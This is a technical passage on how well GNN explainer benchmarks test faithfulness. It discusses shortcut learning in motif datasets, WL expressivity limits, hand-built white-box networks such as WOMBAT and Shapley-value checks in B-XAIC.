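A theorem in the same paper shows why a high correlation obtained in this way would be weak evidence about the function the model computes. A wide enough network of this design can compute any function of the molecule and divide its value among the atoms in proportion to any positive weights. Suppose the prediction for a three-atom molecule is 1.2. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 produce atom scores of (0.2, 0.4, 0.6), and weights of 3, 2 and 1 produce (0.6, 0.4, 0.2). These two sets of scores have a correlation of −1, so the penalty can in principle raise $r$ from −1 to 1 without changing any prediction.

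The penalty hardly affected accuracy for logD, which correlates with Crippen values at 0.50. It reduced accuracy for two measures of how quickly liver cells break a compound down, which correlate with them at only 0.15 and 0.12.

*MolLedger* takes the sensible precaution of testing its explanations on atom properties other than the reference values. For two properties related to how compounds cross a layer of intestinal cells, the reference value was polar surface area, which measures the surface around polar atoms and their hydrogens. The penalty improved the AUROC for hydrogen-bond donors and acceptors, and the paper presents this as a sign that the model learns chemistry beyond the reference values. But hydrogen-bond donors and acceptors are mostly polar atoms, so pushing the atom scores towards polar surface area would improve this AUROC even if the model had learned nothing more.

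## How can a GNN predict well without having learned the rule?

A test set checks only a model's outputs. Many functions can give the right output for every graph in the test set even though their node contributions differ from the rule's. If a trained GNN computes one of these functions instead of the rule, the correlation $r(m,g)$ between the model's own contributions and the rule's can be low despite perfect accuracy.

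Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that GNN benchmarks often penalise explainers for missing a pattern the network never used. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises the pitfalls they describe: a class the network predicts by default, redundant evidence, trivially correct explanations, poorly trained networks, and architectures unsuited to the task.

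### Counting edges instead of finding a motif

Many benchmarks plant a small subgraph, or motif, in a random graph. The motif determines the label and also serves as the ground truth. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, examined four such datasets:

- In BA2Motif, class 1 contains a house (a square with a triangle on top) and class 0 contains a ring of five nodes.
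- In BA2grid, class 1 contains a three-by-three grid and class 0 has no motif.
- In GridHouse, class 1 contains both a grid and a house, and class 0 contains only one of them.
- In HouseColors, the classes differ in whether the house is green or blue.

On each dataset, the best model of each of the three architectures classified all the graphs correctly. But in three of the datasets, a classifier could do equally well from the average degree alone, the average number of neighbours per node. In BA2grid, it is at most 1.93 for class 0 and at least 2.20 for class 1. In GridHouse, the gap between the classes is small, from 2.30 to 2.34, but it still separates them completely.

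In BA2Motif, the average degree is always 2 for graphs with a five-node ring and 2.08 for graphs with a house, because the ring has five edges and the house has six. These averages fit graphs of 25 nodes, with 25 edges in the ring class and 26 in the house class. A GNN needs only one round of message passing to use this difference. Every node starts with the feature 1 and adds up its neighbours' features, which gives its degree. The readout averages the degrees, and a threshold of 2.04 separates the classes.

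In that GNN, each node's contribution is its degree divided by 25. The five nodes of the house have an average degree of 2.6, and the other 20 average 1.95. If the degrees have a standard deviation of 1.6, which is typical of graphs grown this way, the formula for masks gives $r(m,g)=0.4\times0.65/1.6=0.16$. The largest contributions come from well-connected nodes in the random part of the graph, which look the same in both classes.

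Fontanesi and colleagues tested which policy each model had learned by scoring its explanations against the motif and then against a second ground truth that marks every node with more than three neighbours. CAM's AUROCs were as follows.

| Dataset | GESN: motif | GESN: degree | GIN: motif | GIN: degree | GC: motif | GC: degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
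| BA2Motif | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| GridHouse | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

GIN (graph isomorphism network) and GC (a graph convolution) have separate, trained weights for each round. The graph echo state network (GESN) repeats the same kind of update using random, untrained message-passing weights. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the degree policy, whereas the other two learned the motifs. They attribute this to GESN's recursive design, but the experiment does not separate that from the effect of the untrained weights, which could also be responsible.

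The conclusion fits GESN better than it fits GC, because GC matches the degree policy more closely than the motif on BA2Motif. It also assumes that the explainers are faithful, which such datasets are supposed to test. For GIN on BA2grid, integrated gradients gives 0.86 for the motif and 1.00 for degree, which contradicts CAM. Fontanesi and colleagues suspect that gradients favour well-connected nodes when the node features carry no information. However, a second policy certainly exists, because the average degrees do not depend on any explainer.

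In HouseColors, both classes have average degrees between 2.03 and 2.35, so the shortcut is useless. There, CAM and integrated gradients scored at least 0.94 for all three architectures.

According to Chaszczewicz, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) found that explainers that work well for some architectures fail for others. Given these results, some of that difference may arise because the architectures learned different things from the same labels.

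### Recognising part of a motif

A model can also predict correctly using only part of the motif that the ground truth marks, a pitfall called redundant evidence. If only the houses in a dataset contain squares or triangles, either shape alone is enough for a correct prediction, and training does not require the network to detect both. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) also identifies common pitfalls in how researchers generate synthetic data for testing explainers.

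If a network responds equally to the three nodes of the triangle in a 25-node graph, its contributions correlate at 0.74 with the mask for the whole house, or at 0.87 if it responds to the four nodes of the square instead. A perfectly faithful explainer would get the same scores.

One possible remedy is to search for the motif the network actually uses and score explanations against it. This replaces $g$ with an estimate of $m$, so the score is closer to a measure of faithfulness than to explanation correlation. The score's accuracy depends on the quality of the search, which has to include the right candidates.

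### Predicting a class by default

A two-class model can predict well using evidence for only one class. In BA2Motif, it could start from a constant of −1, add 2 if it detects a house, and predict "ring" whenever the total is negative. For a graph with a ring, all the node contributions are then zero and $r(m,g)$ is undefined. An explainer that highlights the ring is highlighting nodes that don't affect the prediction. Averaging over both classes mixes these graphs with those that contain a house, so it is better to report the classes separately.

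A related problem arises with more than two classes, even when the model follows the rule. He and colleagues, in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, trained one linear GNN to decide whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, and another to choose among red, blue and green. With two colours, the single output has to count red neighbours positively and blue ones negatively. With three, each class has its own score, and the gradients for the red score did not give the other colours negative attributions. He and colleagues explain that the model can learn the positive evidence for each class separately.

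For example, a node might have three red neighbours, one blue, one green and five grey. A ground truth of +1 for red and −1 for blue and green has a correlation of 0.84 with the attributions for a red score that only counts red neighbours. The correlation is below 1 because of the choice of output to explain. Explaining the red score minus the blue score would restore the blue neighbour's negative contribution.

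### Rules that the architecture cannot express

A standard GNN cannot learn some rules no matter how long it trains. *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit using the Weisfeiler–Leman (WL) test. The test first colours each node according to its features. In every round, it then recolours each node based on its neighbours' current colours. If two graphs end up with the same collection of colours, a message-passing GNN cannot tell them apart.

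Decalin and bicyclopentyl are a chemical example. Decalin has two six-membered rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings joined by a bond. Both have ten carbon atoms, joined only by single bonds. Every carbon in one molecule has a counterpart in the other with the same kinds of neighbours, the same kinds of neighbours' neighbours, and so on. A GNN that receives only atom types, hydrogen counts and bond types must therefore give both molecules the same output, although only decalin satisfies the rule "contains a six-membered ring".

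The GNN may still score well on a test set with few such pairs by using features that usually accompany six-membered rings, such as aromatic bonds. Adding ring membership to the atom features removes this obstacle, but it also gives the network most of the answer.

A GNN also cannot solve a task that requires counting more steps than its depth, the number of rounds of message passing it performs, so a good benchmark has labels adjusted for this limit.

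### Inputs that cancel noise

The best possible predictor can also rely on an input unrelated to the target. Suppose four sensors form a graph, and the target is a signal that reaches only the first. That sensor records the signal plus drift in the equipment, the second records only the drift, and the other two record nothing relevant. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly. Statisticians call the second sensor a suppressor variable, because it suppresses noise in another input.

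If the ground truth credits only the sensor that receives the signal, it is (1, 0, 0, 0) for a signal of 1. With a drift of −1.5, the readings of the first two sensors are −0.5 and −1.5. The predictor's contributions are then (−0.5, 1.5, 0, 0). They add up to the correct value of 1, but their correlation with the ground truth is −0.58.

Whether this predictor has learned the rule depends on what the rule describes. If it describes how to calculate the target from the readings, the predictor has learned it, since the target is the first reading minus the second and the predictor computes exactly that. If it describes where the signal is, only the first sensor matters. Wilming and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, take the second view. They count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They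 built a dataset with suppressors, and most of the explainers they tested on it failed to distinguish the suppressors from the features associated with the target.

A researcher who uses the model to learn about the world may want that requirement, but an explanation of the model itself has to include the suppressor. The problem mainly affects noisy measurements. When a program computes the label from the graph itself, as in ring detection, there is no noise to cancel.

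### Three benchmarks that should require the ground truth

Faber and colleagues designed three benchmarks to avoid the pitfalls they identified. In *infection*, a GNN predicts how many steps a node is from the nearest infected node, and the ground truth is the path between the two. *Community* concerns groups of densely connected nodes. In *saturation*, the GNN compares red and blue neighbours, which tests how explainers treat evidence against a prediction. The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* uses four message-passing layers by default but one for saturation.

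According to Chaszczewicz, no explainer tested did well on all three tasks. In the saturation task, GNNExplainer treated blue neighbours, which count against a prediction of "red", the same as grey ones, which make no difference.

Later experiments by He and colleagues show why this failure comes from the explainer. Their saturation graphs had 2,000 nodes, including ten red and ten blue. The GNN had one linear layer and no constant term, so it could not predict a class by default. It reached perfect accuracy, and its gradients matched the ground truth. In a one-layer linear network, gradients directly measure what each input contributes to the output, so the match shows that the network had learned the rule.

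GNNExplainer's weights for the same network had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with a mask that marks the edges with positive gradients. When He and colleagues ran it again for the opposite class and subtracted the result, the similarity to the full gradients was 0.974. The network therefore contained the missing negative evidence, and GNNExplainer could recover it by running for the other class.

The infection experiment used random graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and a four-layer GNN that again reached perfect accuracy. An exact search for the path with the largest contribution recovered 99.1% of the true paths. AMP-ave, an existing method that approximates this search, recovered 91.1%. Since both methods explained the same network, the eight-point difference comes from the approximation. The exact search's high score suggests that the network follows the true paths, although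 a control with randomised weights would make this more certain.

The infection benchmark avoids redundant evidence by leaving out many nodes. If a node has two equally short paths to an infected node, either path justifies the label, so He and colleagues scored only nodes with a single shortest path. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) counts 1,057 such nodes in the 5,000-node graph it uses with a two-layer network. Nodes share one class if they are too far from any infection for the network to detect it. These nodes have no ground-truth path, so the scores don't measure how explainers handle them.

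*GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for comparing explainers, recommends the three benchmarks over the older planted-motif datasets. PageRank gave the most accurate explanations on the older datasets, although it ranks edges by their connection to the target node without using the GNN. High accuracy on those datasets therefore cannot show that an explainer describes the GNN.

### Testing whether a model has learned the rule

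**Balanced combinations of motifs.** If the rule is "contains A and B", the training data should include every combination of the two, as in Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues' molecular tasks, so that a model that looks only for A makes errors. In GridHouse, for example, a model that detects only the house would be 75% accurate if the classes are equal in size and class 0 is evenly divided between graphs with only a grid and graphs with only a house.

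But balancing the motifs in GridHouse still leaves another way to predict the label. Neither motif predicts it alone, but graphs with both motifs have more edges per node, so average degree separates the classes perfectly. Designers therefore also need to match graph size and number of edges across the classes, but they can match only the properties they think of.

One can build graphs on which the rule and a shortcut disagree. In BA2Motif, for example, attaching the house to a random tree of 95 nodes instead of 20 gives a graph with 100 nodes and 101 edges, so its average degree is 2.02. The rule still gives "house", but a model that predicts "house" only when the average degree is above 2.04 predicts "ring".

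A model that passes this test might still be counting edges. Every graph with a house has one more edge than it has nodes, and every graph with a ring has equal numbers of each, whatever the size of the tree. One can test for this shortcut by adding an edge to the tree in a graph with a ring, without creating a square or triangle. Each set of conflicting graphs can rule out only the shortcuts it was designed for. If the new graphs also differ from the training data in other ways, a failure doesn't establish that the model relied on the shortcut, since it may be reacting to one of those other differences.

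**Edits with a known effect on the rule.** Removing the bottom edge of a house destroys the square but leaves the triangle. This changes the rule's output but not the output of a model that recognises houses by their triangles.

If the rule is additive, editing molecules can give an estimate of $r(m,g)$. Replacing ethanol's oxygen with hydrogen raises its Crippen logP by 1.03, so the prediction of a model that has learned the rule should rise by the same amount. Repeating this for every atom that has a valid replacement gives two lists of changes, one from the model and one from the rule. The correlation between the lists is $r(m,g)$ for those atoms when credit is defined by replacement.

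Such edits should produce graphs of the kind the model saw in training. Replacing chlorine with hydrogen, as Rasmussen and colleagues did, produced such graphs, but deleting the chlorine node did not. Gradients are a poor substitute for making the edit. He and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of each edge from 1 to 0. Almost all the gradients changed sign along the way in networks that classify whole graphs, but only a small percentage did in networks that classify nodes.

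A benchmark can also exclude rules that a GNN's architecture cannot learn. Fontanesi and colleagues (2025) use WL colouring to search existing molecular datasets for subsets of molecules in which a substructure that the colouring can distinguish occurs in only one class. That substructure becomes the ground truth. They built 15 benchmarks this way from 11 datasets and provide code for more than 2,000 others. ShapeGGen, Zitnik Lab's generator of artificial graphs, instead plants motifs under conditions meant to prevent redundant and trivial explanations.

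Both approaches make a low score easier to interpret because the network could have learned the motif, but neither can show that it did. Selecting molecules by one substructure may leave other differences between the classes, such as molecular size or another substructure that usually occurs with it, and the network could use those instead.

### How much does high accuracy prove?

The edge-counting classifier for BA2Motif gets every prediction right without recognising a house. An explanation of its predictions therefore explains the model but not the phenomenon behind the label, whereas *GraphFramEx* treats an explanation of a correct prediction as explaining both. A larger test set of the same kind would not distinguish this classifier from one that recognises houses. A model that makes no errors on 200 test graphs probably has a true error rate below 1.5%, but only on graphs drawn from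 the same source.

There is nevertheless a good argument for taking accuracy seriously when the data are well balanced. Suppose the inputs vary independently and the rule is a sum, $y=\sum_i g_i(x_i)$. Let $d=f-y$ be the model's error, and let $d_i$ be the part of it that depends on input $i$ alone, found by averaging $d$ over all the other inputs and subtracting the overall mean. Because the inputs are independent, the $d_i$ are uncorrelated with one another and with whatever is left of $d$. Therefore

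$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(d_i)\ \le\ \mathrm{Var}(d)$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's average response to input $i$, and $d_i$ is the difference between $m_i$ and the rule's contribution after both are shifted to have a mean of zero. If a model's mean squared error is 1% of the target's variance, the total variance of the errors in its contributions is therefore at most 1% of the total variance of the true contributions. Such a model has learned the rule almost exactly on average, but individual graphs can still have a low $r(m,g)$ if their true contributions barely differ from node to node.

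Accurate predictions don't show that a GNN has learned the rule unless its inputs vary independently. If two inputs always have the same value, a model can use either one and make no errors. In motif datasets, the presence of a house is correlated with the number of edges in this way. Balancing the data weakens such correlations, so the same accuracy is stronger evidence that a model has learned the rule on HouseColors than on BA2Motif.

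Molecules fall between these extremes. The atoms next to a carbonyl group, for instance, are far from random, but a large and varied dataset contains many combinations of them. Rasmussen and colleagues' results for logP are also mixed. The GNN had learned chlorine's effect, but the random forest relied on an interaction that the rule does not contain. For a regression task on varied molecules, a small prediction error is a reason to expect a high $r(m,g)$, and a few dozen valid atom replacements would be an easy way to check this.

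## What happens when the rule is built into the model?

In a white-box model, a researcher sets the GNN's weights by hand and so knows its decision rule before running any explainer. If an explainer disagrees with the ground truth, the reason cannot be that the network failed to learn the rule. The explanation's score therefore measures faithfulness, as long as the explanation and the ground truth use the same credit convention.

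*Measuring What Matters* (2026) proposes a framework for comparing GNN explainers and argues that explanations should reflect the model's behaviour even where it differs from human-defined labels.

### Hand-built node classifiers

Monti and colleagues (2024), in *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers*, built three types of white-box node classifier. Each relies on a predefined set of features, which they proved are the features that can change the classification. They then tested whether explainers could identify those features. On both synthetic and real data, technical details that a user could easily overlook often affected the explainers in counter-intuitive ways.

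Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, did the same for edges. Their GNN imitates label propagation, which gives each unlabelled node the majority label of its neighbours. A node starts as (1, 0) if it belongs to the first class, (0, 1) if it belongs to the second and (0, 0) if it has no label. One round of message passing is

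$$H_v=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)}X_uW\Big),\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a node has two neighbours in the first class and one in the second. Their states sum to (2, 1). Multiplying by $W$ gives (1, −1), and the ReLU then gives (1, 0). The network subtracts the second entry from the first and applies the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, to get a probability of 0.73 for the first class. In later rounds it first rescales each neighbour's state to length 1, so that every neighbour counts equally.

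The ground truth comes from removing edges. A set of edges is an important subgraph if removing all of it lowers the predicted class's probability to 0.5 or less, but removing only part of it does not. An edge is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. In the example, removing either first-class edge produces a tie, so both are relevant. With three first-class neighbours and one second-class neighbour, removing one first-class edge is not enough, but removing any two produces a tie, so the definition counts all three as relevant even though their evidence is redundant.

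An edge that counts against the prediction is irrelevant under this definition. Nerini and colleagues' axiom requires every relevant edge to have a larger attribution, in absolute value, than every irrelevant one. In the first example, integrated gradients gives all three edges scores of the same size, but the second-class edge's score is negative. These scores describe the network correctly but violate the axiom. Nerini and colleagues use signed attributions in their plots and corrections, which avoids the conflict.

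They tested explainers on random graphs with 1,000 nodes and on three citation networks, explaining the predictions for 100 nodes in each. They prefer the area under the precision–recall curve to the AUROC because irrelevant edges far outnumber relevant ones. Precision is the share of highlighted edges that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant edges that the explainer highlights.

Two failures recurred. In the first, explainers marked an edge into a neighbour as important even though the neighbour's own edge to the target was unimportant, so a label that reached the neighbour would go no further. The correction lowers an edge's score if the next edge on the way to the target falls below a cut-off. On OGBN-ArXiv, the largest of the citation networks, this raised the score of deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, from 0.66 to 0.96, and that of integrated gradients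 from 0.92 to 0.97. GNNExplainer's score barely changed, because it tends to mark every edge along the misleading path as important.

The correction can go wrong when a neighbour's vote is tied. Suppose the target has one neighbour that votes for the predicted class and another that receives one label of each class and so casts no vote. The edge from the tied neighbour to the target is unimportant. But removing the edge that carries the predicted class's label into the tied neighbour would make that neighbour vote for the other class, leaving the target tied. The removed edge is therefore relevant by Nerini and colleagues' definition, yet the correction would lower its score.

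The second failure was numerical. On dense graphs, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) returned scores clustered near zero. LRP passes the output back through the network and divides it at each layer. The final sigmoid is a likely cause of the small scores. Its slope is 0.20 when the predicted class leads by one vote but only about $2\times10^{-9}$ when it leads by 20. Nerini and colleagues multiplied the message weights by a factor below 1, which leaves every classification unchanged. With a factor of 0.25, a lead of 20 votes counts as 5, and the slope is 0.007. After both corrections, deconvolution performed about as well as integrated gradients.

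Rescaling the weights fixes the score by changing the model, not the explainer. The same explainer can therefore get different scores on two networks that classify every node identically.

### Fourteen networks for molecular motifs

*WOMBAT* applies the white-box approach to real molecules. Matuszek and colleagues set the weights of 14 GNNs by hand, each to detect one chemical motif. In these networks, the message from atom $i$ to atom $j$ is

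$$q_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i^\top W_{\text{from}})\odot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j^\top W_{\text{to}})\odot\mathrm{ReLU}(e_{ij}^\top W_e)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. An entry is positive only if the sender, the receiver and the bond are all of the right kind, so each entry works as a logical AND. The receiving atom then adds up its messages:

$$z_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b+\sum_{i\in N(j)}q_{ij}\Big)$$

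A negative bias $b$ sets a minimum number of matching neighbours for an atom to become active. With $b=-3$ and messages of 1, for example, the atom needs at least four.

Pattern 12, the group found in aldehydes, takes one layer. It consists of a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to another non-hydrogen atom. The first feature detects this carbon's double bond to the oxygen, and the second detects its single bond to the other non-hydrogen atom. In propanal (CH₃–CH₂–CH=O), the aldehyde carbon gets (1, 1) and the other three non-hydrogen atoms get (0, 0).

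To turn atom states into a prediction, let $p_v$ be the product of atom $v$'s features after the last layer. Matuszek and colleagues used two readouts:

$$R_1=\max_v p_v,\qquad R_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1-\prod_v\mathrm{ReLU}(1-p_v)\Big)$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are both positive exactly when at least one atom has all the required features. Both equal 1 for propanal. In other molecules, only $R_1$ can exceed 1.

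They validated the networks on molecules from PubChem, a public database, using up to five million in each of three categories. The categories were molecules with the motif, randomly chosen molecules without it, and hard cases that lack it but share at least half of its fingerprint features. Every network classified every molecule correctly at a threshold of 0.5. PubChem supplied five million molecules containing the motif for some patterns but only 24 for Pattern 3 and 34 for Pattern 5, so the evidence on such molecules is uneven. Each network rejected more than five million molecules without its motif, so false positives must be very rare.

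The ground truth is a mask covering every atom in every occurrence of the motif. Matuszek and colleagues scored the explainers by AUROC and by average precision, which summarises the precision–recall curve. If an explainer gives every atom the same score, its average precision equals the share of atoms in the mask, which averages 0.343 here. The table gives means over the 14 patterns.

| Explainer | AUROC, $R_1$ | AUROC, $R_2$ | Average precision, $R_1$ | Average precision, $R_2$ |
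|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.962 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.962 | 0.343 |
| Saliency (size of the gradient) | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0.963 | 0.343 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.816 | 0.812 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.402 | 0.404 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.404 | 0.404 |

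SubgraphX searches for an influential connected subgraph, and PGExplainer trains a small network to score edges. Because SubgraphX and Shapley value sampling require more computation, Matuszek and colleagues ran them on at most 100 molecules containing the motif for each pattern, compared with up to 10,000 for the faster methods.

### Same decisions, different scores

$R_1$ and $R_2$ led to the same decision on every validated molecule, but gradient times input and saliency drop from about 0.97 to chance level when $R_2$ replaces $R_1$. In propanal, the aldehyde carbon has $p_v=1$, so $R_2$ is at its maximum and a small change in the features can't raise the output. Because software also treats the ReLU's slope at an input of zero as zero, every atom gets a score of zero.

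Integrated gradients improves with the same change. Under $R_1$ it ranks the atoms perfectly in every molecule for one of the 14 patterns, compared with 11 under $R_2$. The largest gain is for Pattern 10, a carbon with one hydrogen and three other neighbours, where the mean AUROC rises from 0.870 to 1. Many molecules contain a motif more than once, and the maximum in $R_1$ passes gradients to only one occurrence. Take a molecule with two separate aldehyde groups, and scale all atom and bond features by $\alpha$. Each aldehyde carbon then has $p_v=\alpha^6$, because the product includes two messages with three factors each. $R_1$ is $\alpha^6$ and depends on one group at a time, whereas $R_2$ is $1-(1-\alpha^6)^2$ and depends on both.

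Integrated gradients averages the slopes over inputs that no real molecule matches, such as those with atoms at half strength. The two networks behave differently on these inputs, and a test set of real molecules gives no information about how a model behaves on them.

Even under $R_2$, integrated gradients ranks the atoms imperfectly in 15% of the molecules with Pattern 4. This motif contains a nitrogen with two ethyl groups, and the network has separate circuits for nitrogens with three and with four carbon neighbours. Matuszek and colleagues traced the error in a molecule whose nitrogen has four carbon neighbours, one of which is a methyl group outside the motif. The four-carbon circuit detects the motif in this molecule, but if the methyl is removed, the three-carbon circuit detects it instead, so the prediction doesn't change.

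At partial strength, however, the methyl suppresses one circuit without fully activating the other, and the prediction can drop to zero. On the path from the baseline, the feature that counts four carbons is $\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3-3)$, which stays at zero until $\alpha$ reaches 0.91. Soon after that, a little more methyl raises the output sharply. Integrated gradients includes this steep gradient in its sum, so the methyl gets more credit than some atoms of the motif.

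### A reliable model on which integrated gradients fails

Matuszek and colleagues used this finding to build a second network for Pattern 12, with six layers instead of one. The first layer computes the chemical features and one extra feature that is active in every atom with a neighbour. The next four layers only relay these features. In each of these layers, an atom keeps a feature if it has a neighbour with the extra feature, which is always true in a connected molecule. The last layer combines the features to detect the aldehyde group.

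The relay layers leave the detection rule unchanged on one-hot molecular inputs, and Matuszek and colleagues validated the network on a million molecules. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 test molecules with the original network, but in only 7.6% with the new one. The mean AUROC is still 0.97, so the method usually places most of the motif's atoms near the top. But it often ranks atoms with no logical role above atoms the rule requires.

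A simplified version with one relay layer shows how the credit spreads. The values below were calculated by scaling only the atom features, assuming that every matching factor in a message is 1 at full strength. The Shapley values come from setting atom features to zero and are the same for both networks.

| Atom in propanal | Mask | Integrated gradients, original network | Integrated gradients, one relay layer | Shapley values |
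|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| CH₂ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| CH | 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| O | 1 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| AUROC | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation with mask | | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1 |

In the original network, the aldehyde carbon receives both messages, so its features enter the product twice and those of the other two atoms enter once. Integrated gradients therefore gives it twice as much credit as each of the others. In the relay network, the end carbon's signal adds to what the CH₂ group passes on. Without that signal, the sum is still high enough for $R_2$ to reach 1, so the prediction stays the same. The end carbon still gets 4% of the credit because its signal raises the output earlier on the integration path.

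Even with a white-box model, people can agree that the original network uses exactly three of propanal's atoms and still disagree about how much credit each deserves. The rule needs all three equally, which supports the Shapley values, while the network's arithmetic uses the aldehyde carbon twice, which supports integrated gradients. Both methods have an AUROC of 1, but the correlation with the mask is 0.82 for integrated gradients and 1 for the Shapley values.

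In another of Matuszek and colleagues' networks, the convention affects even which atoms should get any credit. This network uses GINEConv, a standard message-passing layer, to detect molecules that contain both fluorine and a carbonyl group. It represents an oxygen atom internally as a list of zeros, the same as an atom whose features have been set to zero. Setting the oxygen's features to zero therefore changes nothing, so integrated gradients and Shapley value sampling both give it no credit. But deleting the oxygen would remove the carbonyl group and change the prediction. The mask includes the oxygen, so both methods lose points for an attribution that is correct under their own definition of absence.

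Integrated gradients has a mean AUROC of 0.71 on this network, Shapley value sampling 0.65 and saliency 0.79. Only saliency produced perfect rankings, in three of 9,999 molecules. Matuszek and colleagues think saliency credits the oxygen by accident, because the credit comes from the slopes of feature entries that are zero in the actual molecule.

### Do the results carry over to trained networks?

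Hand-set weights produce internal states that training might never produce. After the last layer of most *WOMBAT* networks, nearly all atoms have a state of exactly zero. PGExplainer scores an edge from the final states of its two ends, so it can't tell which edges between two such atoms belong to the motif. It did well only on Pattern 12. When Matuszek and colleagues rebuilt that network to move the decisive feature to the aldehyde carbon's neighbours, PGExplainer's share of perfect rankings fell to 5%.

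GNNExplainer also did well only on Pattern 12. Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of GNNExplainer's settings on one molecule with Pattern 14, and none produced a correct attribution. Yet its mean AUROC on the GINEConv network was 0.71, the same as integrated gradients. Its near-chance average on the main networks is therefore a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

Matuszek and colleagues warn against using *WOMBAT* mainly as a leaderboard. Researchers can use it to show that a failure is possible and trace its cause, but not to measure how often the same failure occurs after ordinary training. Its motifs are also limited to those without rings, because standard message passing cannot detect rings in general. This excludes about two thirds of the 4,860 patterns in the source they drew from, including benzene rings, the usual test case for molecular explanations.

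### Trained networks and an exact rule

B-XAIC still uses trained networks and tries to show that they have learned the rule. The GNN's seven tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus, any halogen, an indole (a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring with a nitrogen), any of 480 problem patterns known as PAINS, more than four rings, and a ring with more than six atoms. Proszewska and colleagues focus on the GIN architecture, which has a weighted F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.92 on every task.

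In five of the tasks, the pattern's atoms were replaced with carbon and the original labels were kept. The F1 score fell from 0.998 to 0 for boron and from 0.993 to 0.086 for indole, so the network evidently needs those atoms. For PAINS, the score fell less, from 0.94 to 0.40, which suggests that the network also uses other cues in that task.

The table shows selected results for GIN, averaged over the tasks. For molecules without a relevant substructure, the last column gives the share in which no atom's score is an outlier.

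| Explainer | AUROC with pattern | No outliers without pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Saliency | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Deconvolution | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| DnX | 0.60 | 0.22 |

PGMExplainer fits a probabilistic model to the network's predictions, and DnX explains a simpler GNN trained to imitate the original. The methods that locate patterns best also tend to mark atoms when there is no pattern to find. But an explainer can get a high value in the last column by giving every atom the same score, because it then never produces an outlier.

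Proszewska and colleagues also compared six architectures to see whether more accurate models get better explanations. For each task they correlated the models' F1 scores with their explanation scores, which average the two measures in the table. For node explanations the correlation was 0.93 for counting rings, 0.80 for indole, 0.73 for large rings and 0.50 for PAINS. It was between −0.13 and 0.20 for the three single-atom tasks, which is unsurprising because nearly all the models solve them almost perfectly and so differ little in accuracy. For edge explanations only ring counting had a strong correlation, at 0.93. With so few architectures, one or two models can determine the correlation. Still, the node results fit the view that explanation scores are poor partly because some models have not learned the rule.

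#### Shapley values of the rule and of the network

Anyone can test a Shapley-based explainer without a trained network by running it on the rule itself and comparing its output with the rule's exact Shapley values.

The exact calculation also covers interactions, the part of the output that appears only when a whole set of atoms is present. A single indole has one nonzero interaction, which involves all nine of its atoms. A method that considers only pairs has to approximate it with 36 pairwise interactions whose true values are all zero. This error comes entirely from the method, because the model's rule is built in rather than learned.

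Proszewska and colleagues then calculated exact Shapley values for the trained GIN as well, by deleting atoms in every possible combination. This was feasible for 22 to 100 small molecules per task. They scored the network's own values against the rule's atoms by AUROC:

| Task | F1 of the GIN | Mean AUROC | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phosphorus | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
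| Halogen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Indole | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| PAINS | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Large ring | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The table directly measures how closely a trained network's contributions follow the rule, using AUROC in place of $r(m,g)$. For single atoms and indole, agreement is nearly perfect, so a low explanation score on those tasks is good evidence against the explainer. For PAINS, an explainer that reproduced the network's Shapley values without error would average only 0.77 on these molecules. It would score 0.10 on one molecule, because the network gives most of the pattern's atoms less credit than the atoms around them.

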